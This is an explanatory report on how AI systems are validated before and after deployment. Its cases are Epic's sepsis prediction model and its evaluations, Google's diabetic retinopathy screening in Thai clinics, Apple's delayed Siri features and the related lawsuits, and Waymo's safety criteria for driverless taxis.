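In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis using criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or diagnosis codes accompanied by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

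The model's AUROC was 0.63. In a hundred random pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would give the patient with sepsis the higher score in about 63, whereas Epic's figures implied 76 to 83. Michigan's hospital alerted staff at a score of 6 or more. At that threshold, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

For every 1,000 stays, these counts work out as follows.

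| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model caught 22 of 66 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Of its 181 alerts, 22 were correct, a positive predictive value of 12%. An alert raised a patient's chance of sepsis from 6.6% to about 12%. The absence of an alert lowered it only to about 5.4%, so staff could not safely treat it as reassurance.

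Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but about five of the 22 patients, so staff would have to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whom the alarm might help. That could be worthwhile for treating sepsis earlier if each check took a minute or two. But the scores update all day, and a patient can set off the alarm more than once. Staff would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

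People who get that many false alarms tend to stop responding, a problem known as alert fatigue. STAT reports that doctors ignored the alerts or hospitals turned them off.

### Why the results were worse than Epic's

In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, objected to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes alone. He did not accuse Epic of a miscalculation. Billing codes depend partly on whether doctors recognised the sepsis, and they give little idea of when it began. A model that predicts the codes well may be predicting what doctors will diagnose and charge for.

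A result from another hospital system fits this explanation. Cull and colleagues used diagnosis codes to define sepsis and found an AUROC of 0.83 for the original model (cited in Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The patients were also different, so the definition may account for only part of the gap.

The original model also used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score can rise in response. A test that includes scores from after the order will credit the model with predicting something the doctor already suspected. Statisticians call this label leakage, because information about the answer is already in the inputs.

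Differences in patients between hospitals, a form of distribution shift, also affected the model's performance. A study of nine hospitals, reported in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the original model and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the model caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

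### Counting only predictions made before treatment

Another Michigan team, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, ran the most direct test of leakage in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They used 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score up to a cutoff time, and they varied that cutoff. In the strictest test, the cutoff was when a doctor first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement (a blood test often used when sepsis is possible).

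| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The excellent result in the first row would mislead a hospital that saw only that row, because it includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, when a prediction is useless. The model was no better than chance in the last row, which is closest to the warning hospitals wanted because doctors had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria in 84.8% of sepsis stays.

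The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is not all due to leakage, because less information is available early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The strict test may also be slightly unfair, because half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days and had longer to reach a high score. Even so, the AUROC of Epic's model fell further than the comparison model's and ended up lower.

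### Epic's reply and its second model

Epic disputed the 2021 study. According to Healthcare Innovation, a spokesperson said the system had "helped clinicians save thousands of lives" and cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which use of the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Epic also argued that Michigan had chosen a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms.

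The threshold can't explain the poor result. Michigan used 6, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed even more cases, and the AUROC would have stayed at 0.63.

Sound evidence on deaths would matter more than any measure of accuracy. Cull and colleagues found that the odds of a sepsis-related death in hospital fell by 44% after an alert based on the model was introduced, but Dutta and colleagues warn that this before-and-after comparison has a high risk of bias. It relied on billing codes, and a hospital that pays more attention to sepsis will also diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among sepsis patients even if the alert prevents no deaths.

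Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work on a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). Version 2 consists of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It also uses Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis that combines suspected infection with signs of organ dysfunction. Sepsis-3 dates from 2016, two years before Epic released its first model, though Epic told Becker's that the definition did not exist when it developed that model.

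Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it, which STAT (2022) called a major shift in policy. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 of the model, but more than 100 still used the original.

### Is the second model better?

Wong, who led the 2021 study, later helped test both versions on the same patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had trained version 2 on local data. Version 2's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and was higher at every site. Epic's own figures for version 2, 0.83 to 0.86, were realistic this time. The AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors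 showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so the original model's worst fault seems to have largely gone.

False alarms remained common. When each site's threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. The threshold needed ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts, or miss far more cases, than it expected.

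The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alarm caught about 42% of all cases there (0.6 × 0.699).

Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 of the model at Mass General Brigham before deciding whether to use it. They ran it during 198,494 encounters without showing staff the scores. The same scores had an AUROC of 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, 0.94 under a definition derived from Medicare's and 0.85 under the CDC's.

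About two thirds of those encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Most of these patients are easy to distinguish from people with sepsis, so including them raises the AUROC. Among emergency patients admitted to the hospital, it was only 0.75. Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance when they counted only scores from before treatment, but the AUROC also dropped to 0.75 when they stopped counting at the first lactate order. That drop is hard to interpret because a measure that gives more weight to correct alerts improved at the same time.

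*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, tested version 2 of the model at three Boston-area hospitals without local training. The AUROC was 0.86 with one score per stay, but 0.62 across the predictions made throughout the stay. The second analysis found 24 false alerts for every correct one.

The difference arises because the usual method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, but the highest score in the entire stay for everyone else. False alarms from earlier in a sepsis patient's stay therefore didn't count. Patients without sepsis mostly had short stays, which left little time for false alarms. Assessing every prediction avoids these problems, but the result depends on how far ahead the model is supposed to predict. The locally trained versions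 did much better on similar tests, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86, so the lack of local training may explain part of the poor result.

| Evaluation of version 2 | Local training | AUROC per stay | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | Yes | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
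| Tuttle and colleagues, Tufts Medicine | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later correct ones. None of the three evaluations measured whether the model reduced deaths.

### What the FDA reviews before sale

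Epic released its original model without clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before sale. Some software counts as a device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain programs that support medical decisions. To qualify for this exclusion, a program must use ordinary medical information to support a health professional's decision, without analysing medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on the software. A program that matches a diagnosis to published treatment guidelines usually qualifies, but one that looks for tumours in scans needs FDA review.

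Most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA often accepts laboratory tests and results on stored patient data as evidence, without a clinical trial. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route instead, and the riskiest devices normally need clinical evidence. FDA review adds an outside check on the maker's claims, but a device can pass it without anyone having tested it in routine care.

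The FDA interpreted the exclusion narrowly in its 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. It listed alarms for life-threatening conditions such as sepsis among the programs it regards as devices. In 2024, it authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a tool made by Prenosis.

The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. Under the earlier version, software that gave one recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Companies can now sell more decision-support software without prior review, which leaves more of the checking to hospitals. Sepsis alarms probably benefit less from the change, because staff who have to act quickly have little time to review the basis for an alert.

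Devices that do pass review can still have problems soon afterwards. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them were involved in a total of 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. Most of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials.

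The study can't prove that missing trials caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps because they sell more units and so have more chances to discover a fault. A low recall count doesn't prove quality either. Epic's original model missed two thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan, and this became known only because researchers compared its scores with patients' records.

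### An accurate system in unsuitable clinics

Google's eye-screening system had a different problem. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. On stored images from Thailand's national screening programme, it caught 97% of the cases needing referral, compared with 74% for human graders (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program*, 2019).

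For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues then watched nurses use the system at 11 Thai clinics. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken, so some photographs came out too dim or blurred. Of 1,838 images in the first six months, the system rejected 393, or 21%, as too poor to assess. It was designed to reject doubtful images, which reduces wrong diagnoses. But the clinics had to refer those patients to a specialist, who might be a long journey away, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture.

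Slow internet connections also delayed uploads and lengthened queues. A test on stored photographs could not have revealed these problems, because the pictures already existed and nobody was waiting for a result.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports a later study of the system in 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand. The system caught 91.4% of cases that threatened the patient's sight, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who reviewed the images. Both were correct about roughly 95% of the patients without such disease. These results support the system's accuracy under real conditions, though another clinic may lack suitable rooms or specialists for the patients it refers.

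### Is the hospital ready too?

Some of these failures were beyond any hospital's control. If the original Epic model's scores before treatment were no better than chance, staff training could not have made it useful. Other failures depended on conditions that a site can change. A clinic can darken a room, and a hospital can choose a suitable threshold or obtain blood counts sooner. A developer can therefore show that a model is worth trying, but not that it is ready for every hospital that might buy it.

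Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, propose assessing the receiving institution separately. They consider whether the system fits the institution's procedures, whether the institution has suitable data and funding beyond the pilot, whether qualified people can review the results, and whether the legal position is clear. The institution might then decide to stop, run only a pilot, or expand. For a sepsis alarm, a hospital would need to know who responds to an alert overnight and what that person can do.

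Their evidence comes from two of their own projects in a public school system. One estimated children's body measurements from photographs. The team collected its first data and built an early model within two months, but then needed more than six months to extend data collection to other schools, largely because it had to get approvals and access. The proposal has no numerical thresholds, and two projects are too few to show that it predicts which deployments will succeed.

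One objection to site checks is that they shift work from the seller to the buyer. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 encounters to train version 2, and a small hospital may have neither the data nor the specialists to train its own model. Checking a finished model takes much less. If 3% of encounters involve sepsis, a silent trial of about 1,700 encounters would include about 50 cases. An alarm that caught 30 of them would have an estimated sensitivity of 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. That estimate is too rough for fine adjustments, but a trial of this size would be enough to identify an alarm that catches only one case in three.

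## Apple's delayed Siri: announced in 2024 and held back for quality

Hospitals learned how weak Epic's sepsis model was after they had bought it. Apple found the faults in a new version of Siri, the voice assistant on its phones, before customers could use it, and postponed the release. But it had already advertised the new features to people who were buying phones.

Apple introduced Siri in 2011, and for most of the time since, it handled simple commands such as setting a timer. In June 2024, at its annual developers' conference, Apple showed a version that could draw on a user's emails and messages, recognise what was on the screen and control apps more precisely. In one demonstration, a user asked about their mother's flight and lunch reservation, and Siri found the answers in Mail and Messages, according to MacRumors' *Siri Settlement Approved* (2026). Apple then advertised the features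 on its website and in a television commercial with the actor Bella Ramsey. They were a selling point of the iPhone 16, which Apple launched that September.

### The delay, on and off the record

Apple meant to include the features in iOS 18, its phone software for that year. On 7 March 2025, it said they would take longer than it had thought and that it expected to release them "in the coming year" (Axios, *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri*, 2025). Silicon UK's *Apple Confirms AI Improvements to Siri Delayed To 2026* says Apple gave no reason. Apple also took down a video of one of its 2024 advertisements (Axios, *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence*, 2025).

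Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, gave the fullest on-the-record explanation in a series of interviews in June 2025. He said that the 2024 video showed real software and that Apple had expected to release it within months. Further work did not make this first version reliable enough, so the team moved to a second architecture.

The success rates that people usually quote come from unnamed sources. A week after the postponement, Bloomberg described a staff meeting led by Robby Walker, the senior director in charge of Siri. According to its sources, Walker said that Apple had delayed the features because of their quality, and that they worked properly only two thirds to 80% of the time (*Apple’s Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes*, The Edge Malaysia, 2025). Apple declined to comment on the meeting.

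These figures are plausible and fit Federighi's explanation, but they are weak evidence of the actual failure rate. The report does not specify which requests Apple tested, how often it repeated them or what counted as working. The range could cover different features, or the same features at different times.

Bloomberg reported that Apple used a video mock-up in its 2024 demonstration and had only a barely working prototype. Federighi said the software was real, but it could still have been a very unreliable prototype.

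The second attempt was also slow. PYMNTS's *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Claims It Misled Investors* cites press reports from February 2026 that some features were slipping from March to May and others to September. Apple announced the rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, that June. It uses Google's AI, as The Indian Express' *Apple’s Siri got an AI brain transplant* explains, and combines on-device models with larger ones on servers. It is unclear how much of the architecture Federighi described in 2025 survived the move to Google's technology.

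Apple released Siri AI with iOS 27 in mid-September 2026, about 18 months after the postponement, but still called it a beta, or test version. Engadget's *If you don't like using Siri* reports that users at first needed a recent device and had to make requests in English, and that some had to join a waiting list. Apple planned to add five languages from October, and Siri AI has since expanded beyond English.

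### What a demonstration proves

Walker's demonstration of the unreleased features at the 2025 staff meeting was a success by the research standard. Siri found his driver's licence number and specific photographs of a child, put content into an email and added the recipients.

The demonstration did not show how often the features worked. If an attempt succeeds two thirds of the time, three independent attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one success. A film crew would therefore have little trouble getting footage of a feature that is too unreliable for customers, who need the first attempt to work.

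The person giving a demonstration also chooses the request and usually knows where the answer is. Customers have years of old messages, several contacts with the same first name and plans that changed after the first email, and they ask for several things at once. If answering a question about a flight and a lunch takes three steps, and each independently succeeds 90% of the time, the whole request succeeds only about 73% of the time. That is within the range Walker reportedly gave.

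A research team could be proud of that result on a hard test, but a phone owner expects much more. The result is better than the best model's on Li and colleagues' simulated business tasks, though those tasks differed from Siri's.

### Two failures a day

If someone makes ten requests a day and Siri handles 80% of them correctly, they will see two failures a day on average, or about 60 a month. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates. Its last column assumes that failures are independent.

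| Success rate | Average failures per day | Days with no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 3.3 | 1 in 58 |
| 80% | 2 | 1 in 9 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 3 in 5 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9 in 10 |

The software developer Willison (2025) called a failure rate between a fifth and a third unacceptable for a consumer product like Siri. An assistant that saves 20 seconds when it is right (B) and wastes two minutes when it is wrong (C) needs a success rate of about 86% to break even, based on the threshold C/(B + C).

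Some failures would be much worse than losing two minutes. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* lists requests that the new Siri accepts, including finding a door code in a text message, sending the day's photos to a friend and moving a meeting to Thursday. If Siri can't find the door code, the user can search for it by hand. If it gives an old code, the user may not notice the mistake until they reach the door. Photos sent to the wrong person may be impossible to take back, and a meeting moved to the wrong day also wastes other people's time.

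Apple could reasonably have accepted more failures in searches than in messages sent on the user's behalf, especially if Siri reported when it had found nothing. Having Siri ask for confirmation before sending anything would also prevent some of the worst mistakes, though it would add a step.

Apple had not always been so strict. Daring Fireball's *Siri Is Super Dumb and Getting Dumber* (2025) reports that in January 2025 Paul Kafasis asked the version of Siri then available who had won each Super Bowl. On the most charitable reading, it named the right winner for 20 of the 58 games played, or 34%. A wrong football result does little harm, which may explain why Apple tolerated it. Still, Walker's claim that Apple wanted to release features only when they were polished is hard to reconcile with a product that got two thirds of these questions wrong.

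### What the early advertising cost

Customers sued Apple for false advertising on 19 March 2025, less than two weeks after the postponement. Apple agreed in May 2026 to settle for $250 million. The settlement covers US customers who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, a 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) counts roughly 37 million such devices. The customers' lawyers told the court they knew of no earlier case alleging that a high-profile campaign had advertised AI falsely.

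A judge gave preliminary approval to the $250 million settlement on 17 July 2026. Each eligible device is due $25, or up to $95 if few people claim. The total includes an estimated $70 million in lawyers' fees, according to Mealey's *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple's Misleading AI Claims* (2026). The remaining $180 million would cover $25 payments for about 7 million devices, a fifth of those eligible. Customers have until 21 December 2026 to claim (AppleInsider, *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features*, 2026). The hearing on final approval is on 24 February 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Apple може виплатити власникам iPhone по $95 через затримку Siri AI*. Because the parties settled, the court will probably never rule on whether the advertisements broke the law.

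The settlement does not resolve a separate shareholder suit. Investors led by South Korea's National Pension Service say that Apple overstated what Siri could do and that its share price fell when the truth emerged. In February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that there was no proof it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected, according to CNA's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction*. Kessler Topaz, the investors' law firm, says both sides had submitted their arguments on that request by August.

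The consumer suit resulted from advertising the features too early, and only indirectly from delaying them. If Apple had waited to announce the features until they worked, it could have taken the same 18 months without breaking a promise. Releasing them in spring 2025 would not have removed the problem either, because customers could have complained that the features failed a third of the time. Bloomberg reported that Federighi had warned other executives that the features weren't working as advertised.

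The $250 million comes to about $7 per eligible device, which is small next to the price of an iPhone. Apple may have lost more by falling behind competitors, but that is much harder to measure. Kessler Topaz, presenting the investors' side of a dispute, says that Morgan Stanley downgraded Apple after the postponement and cited a consumer survey suggesting that fewer people would upgrade to the iPhone 16. Phone sales also depend on many other things. In August 2026, The New York Sun's *Siri Gets Smarter but Remains No Match for ChatGPT* called the rebuilt Siri a big improvement but still placed it behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

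### The case for an earlier, limited release

A company can protect customers without withholding an assistant until it is ready for everyone. It can give early access to volunteers who know that the product is unfinished, and learn from how they use it. It can also release the safer functions first. Apple might have offered Siri's personal search in 2025 and held back the ability to send messages.

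Amazon released its upgraded Alexa to volunteers first. When Apple postponed its Siri features, Amazon had announced the upgrade but not released it, according to a CNBC report that the Wisconsin School of Business quotes. At the end of March 2025, Amazon began offering the new assistant, Alexa+, to a limited number of US customers in what it called early access.

Independent evidence on how well the new Alexa worked consists largely of reviewers' experiences. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*, who tried it that summer, enjoyed talking to it but found it unreliable. It ignored a request to cancel an alarm, a task the old Alexa had handled without trouble, and misreported which cheese grater a review site recommended. These anecdotes don't establish a failure rate, but they support Walker's remark that competitors might have launched products in the same state as Apple's, or worse.

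Amazon's early access limited the number of people who experienced these failures, and it let the company study real requests while Apple was still testing in private. But although the assistant was better at conversation, volunteers could no longer depend on its alarms. Limited access works best if users can easily return to the old version and the company doesn't use the unfinished features to sell hardware.

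Apple later did something similar with Siri AI. It gave developers a test version in June 2026, planned a public test for July and then used a waiting list at launch. It could have tried this on a smaller scale a year earlier, though the team might have learned little from testing the first architecture if it already intended to replace it.

### How well the released Siri works

Before the launch, SlashGear's *We Tried The New Siri Beta* reported the test closest to Apple's original promise. It put unusual questions, modelled on the 2024 demonstration, to an early test version and judged Siri effectively on par with what Apple had shown. Siri had "plenty of misfires" but succeeded more often than it failed. Cult of Mac repeated three of Apple's keynote demonstrations with a reviewer's own data, and nearly all the tests went as well as Apple's examples.

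The journalist David Pogue gave the finished version 125 requests. Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026) describes some surprising successes and "a few failures", several of which involved connections to other apps. Pogue chose the requests himself and had used the test version all summer, so he probably knew better than most people what to ask.

*A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026) also logs Pogue's requests over a hectic 24 hours. Siri failed on two of the first 14. It couldn't find a photo of him with Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive until recently, and when he asked for the nearest food, it sent him to a vending machine inside a locked government building. That is a success rate of 86%, but with so few requests the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 98%. The log can't show that the released Siri is more reliable than the version Apple withheld. Pogue was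 still delighted with Siri, perhaps because both mistakes were easy to spot and caused him little trouble.

Other mistakes were less obvious. Techlicious' *Is the New Siri Really Better* reports that a test version returned an older payment when asked for the latest transaction in Messages, and corrected itself only when told. BGR's *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* describes requests that got no response and a time when Siri said a film was not playing, although a cinema ten minutes away was showing it.

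Some old functions also seem to have worsened. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, praises the new abilities but says that pausing audio now takes several seconds. The podcaster podfeet (2026), in *Siri Successes and Failures*, found Siri quick at searching old emails but "very hit or miss" during walks, when she had relied on it for many tasks. Regression tests should catch such faults.

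The reviews moderately support the decision not to release the 2025 version to everyone. Apple eventually delivered roughly what it had advertised, and most of the reported failures were mild. The reviews don't show that the whole delay was necessary, or that a small trial in 2025 would have gone badly, because none of the reviewers tested the version Apple held back. A fair comparison would give both versions the same requests, several times each, and count wrong actions separately from failed searches.

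## Waymo: written criteria for removing the human driver

Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published twelve criteria for approving its software, but not the pass marks. Apple likewise never published the success rate Siri had to reach before release. Driverless cars grew out of a contest with one simple criterion.

In the Grand Challenge of October 2005, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $2 million for the fastest vehicle to finish a 132-mile course in the Mojave Desert within ten hours, with nobody on board. Teams received the route as a list of coordinates shortly before the start, and their vehicles met no pedestrians or oncoming traffic. No vehicle had got as far as eight miles the year before, but in 2005 five of the 23 finalists finished. Stanley, a modified Volkswagen from Stanford University, won in just under seven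 hours.

Finishing once was enough to show that a machine could drive that far over rough ground by itself, but a taxi service has to succeed every day, on public streets among people who have not agreed to be part of a test.

A vehicle could pass a test like DARPA's and still drive terribly. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It showed six of the 14 driving skills they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. At that rate, it would have a 67% chance of covering 132 miles without a crash.

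A German research project gave passengers rides in three driverless prototypes in May 2023. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (Loba, Graubohm and Maurer, 2024) describes five release stages, starting with a person driving at about 5 km/h. A committee assessed the remaining risk before each stage. Although the prototypes carried passengers, the last stage permitted only a public demonstration on a test track.

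Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). IIHS is a US research body funded by insurers.

### Where the software may drive

Waymo's cars do all the driving without human supervision, but only within an operational design domain. This is the set of conditions the system is designed for, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. In 2022, the domain for Waymo's taxis covered ordinary streets in Phoenix and San Francisco but excluded freeways and parking lots (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*).

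Restricting the domain lets a company release a system that isn't ready for every road. If a problem appears, the company can stop driving in fog or on freeways, for example, and continue elsewhere. But conditions on an approved street can still change suddenly. Traffic lights can lose power, or a police officer may start directing traffic by hand.

The same domain can also involve a different mix of driving conditions in different places. Waymo might approve driving in rain up to a certain intensity, and one city might get far more of that rain than another.

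### Why test miles cannot settle the matter

The obvious way to show that a driverless car is safe is to drive it a long way and count the crashes. In 2016, RAND, a US research organisation, calculated how far that would have to be for fatal crashes. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the number of miles without a fatality needed to show, at 95% confidence, that driverless cars are no worse is

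n = 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

*Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) quotes RAND's illustration that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover this distance. A single fatality would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing an improvement takes longer because it requires distinguishing two similar rates. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND figure of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement.

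The human rate has since changed a little, to 1.20 per 100 million miles in 2024, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. That rate would reduce the first figure to about 250 million.

A company could accumulate these miles with safety drivers at the wheel, but the result would partly measure how well the drivers intervened. Without safety drivers, the company has to release the cars before it has the evidence to justify doing so.

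The software also changes too often for one version to accumulate enough miles. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* mentions one release on 20 August 2025 and another on 5 November, 11 weeks later. Waymo's fleet was then driving about 2 million miles a week, so it would have covered about 22 million miles between the two releases, less than a tenth of RAND's figure. Treating all versions as one system makes the sample larger, but assumes that no update introduced a dangerous fault.

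RAND's calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply sent to a mailing list of safety engineers, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, which justify some confidence in it before it goes on the road. Its writer and colleagues therefore calculate how much a clean driving record adds to that prior confidence. This approach is more realistic, but the prior confidence has to come from something other than miles driven.

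### Twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, all of whom worked for Waymo, sets out what the company uses instead. Industry standards and regulation define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. This definition allows for some crashes but requires the residual risk to be acceptable. It does not specify who decides what is acceptable, or how.

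The criteria fall roughly into three groups.

| What Waymo examines | Criteria | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The design | System safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation | Analyses of faulty parts, attacks and foreseeable misuse, and a test for each written requirement |
| The driving | Collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, impeded progress, rules of the road, vulnerable road users, high-severity assessment | Simulations, track tests and records of real driving |
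| The handling of known problems | Conservative severity estimates, risk management, field safety | Bugs rated by the worst harm they could plausibly cause, deadlines for serious risks, and monitoring of the fleet |

Several criteria assess Waymo's staff as much as the car. Under risk management, for example, Waymo escalates any risk still above "very low" after safeguards and tracks whether the people responsible resolve it on time. The criterion for vulnerable road users (pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists) combines evidence about them from all the other criteria.

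In Waymo's collision avoidance tests, another road user does something sudden, such as running a red light at speed, and the software has to respond. Waymo compares the result with that of NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a driver who is sober and always looking at the danger.

The model driver never looks away from the road, which no human can manage all the time. It also has an advantage, which Kusano and colleagues acknowledge, because Waymo tries braking, swerving left and swerving right and counts whichever turned out best, whereas a real driver has to choose one. In reconstructions of real fatal collisions, the model driver prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when reacting to somebody else's mistake. The model driver is a much harder standard to meet than the average motorist's record, which includes drunk and distracted driving.

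The software does not have to beat the model in every scenario. Waymo groups scenarios by the type of conflict and the other road user involved, and sets a minimum score for each group. This stops good results with cars from hiding bad results with cyclists, though a group's score can still hide a weakness in one scenario.

Most of the tests are simulations that use recorded or synthetic sensor data, which lets Waymo finish them within several weeks. Waymo uses track tests to check that the simulations are realistic. Because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, the scores can't be used to calculate a crash rate. The scores also leave out sensor failures, which Waymo examines separately.

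**Predicted collision risk.** Waymo estimates a crash rate by combining collisions and near misses from testing and past operations with simulations of how such events might have turned out. It sorts the predicted collisions by severity and compares their rates per million miles with those of human drivers. The reviewers consider how certain the difference is, whether the new version does worse than the last one, and how large the planned fleet is.

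This partly avoids RAND's problem because less serious crashes are much more common. According to Waymo, human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, about 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough to show that a car was no worse than they are. For crashes with serious injuries, at 0.21 per million miles, it would take about 14 million miles.

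The weak point is inferring the risk of fatal crashes from the record of minor ones. A car that rarely bumps into anything at 10 miles per hour will probably have fewer fatal crashes too, but it could have a rare fault that appears only at high speed.

**High-severity scenarios.** Under another criterion, Waymo looks directly for such faults. It lists situations that could injure someone badly, estimates how much of the foreseeable range the list covers, and examines how the software performs in them. It also tracks how quickly its staff discover new situations, because finding several in every month of driving would show that the list is incomplete.

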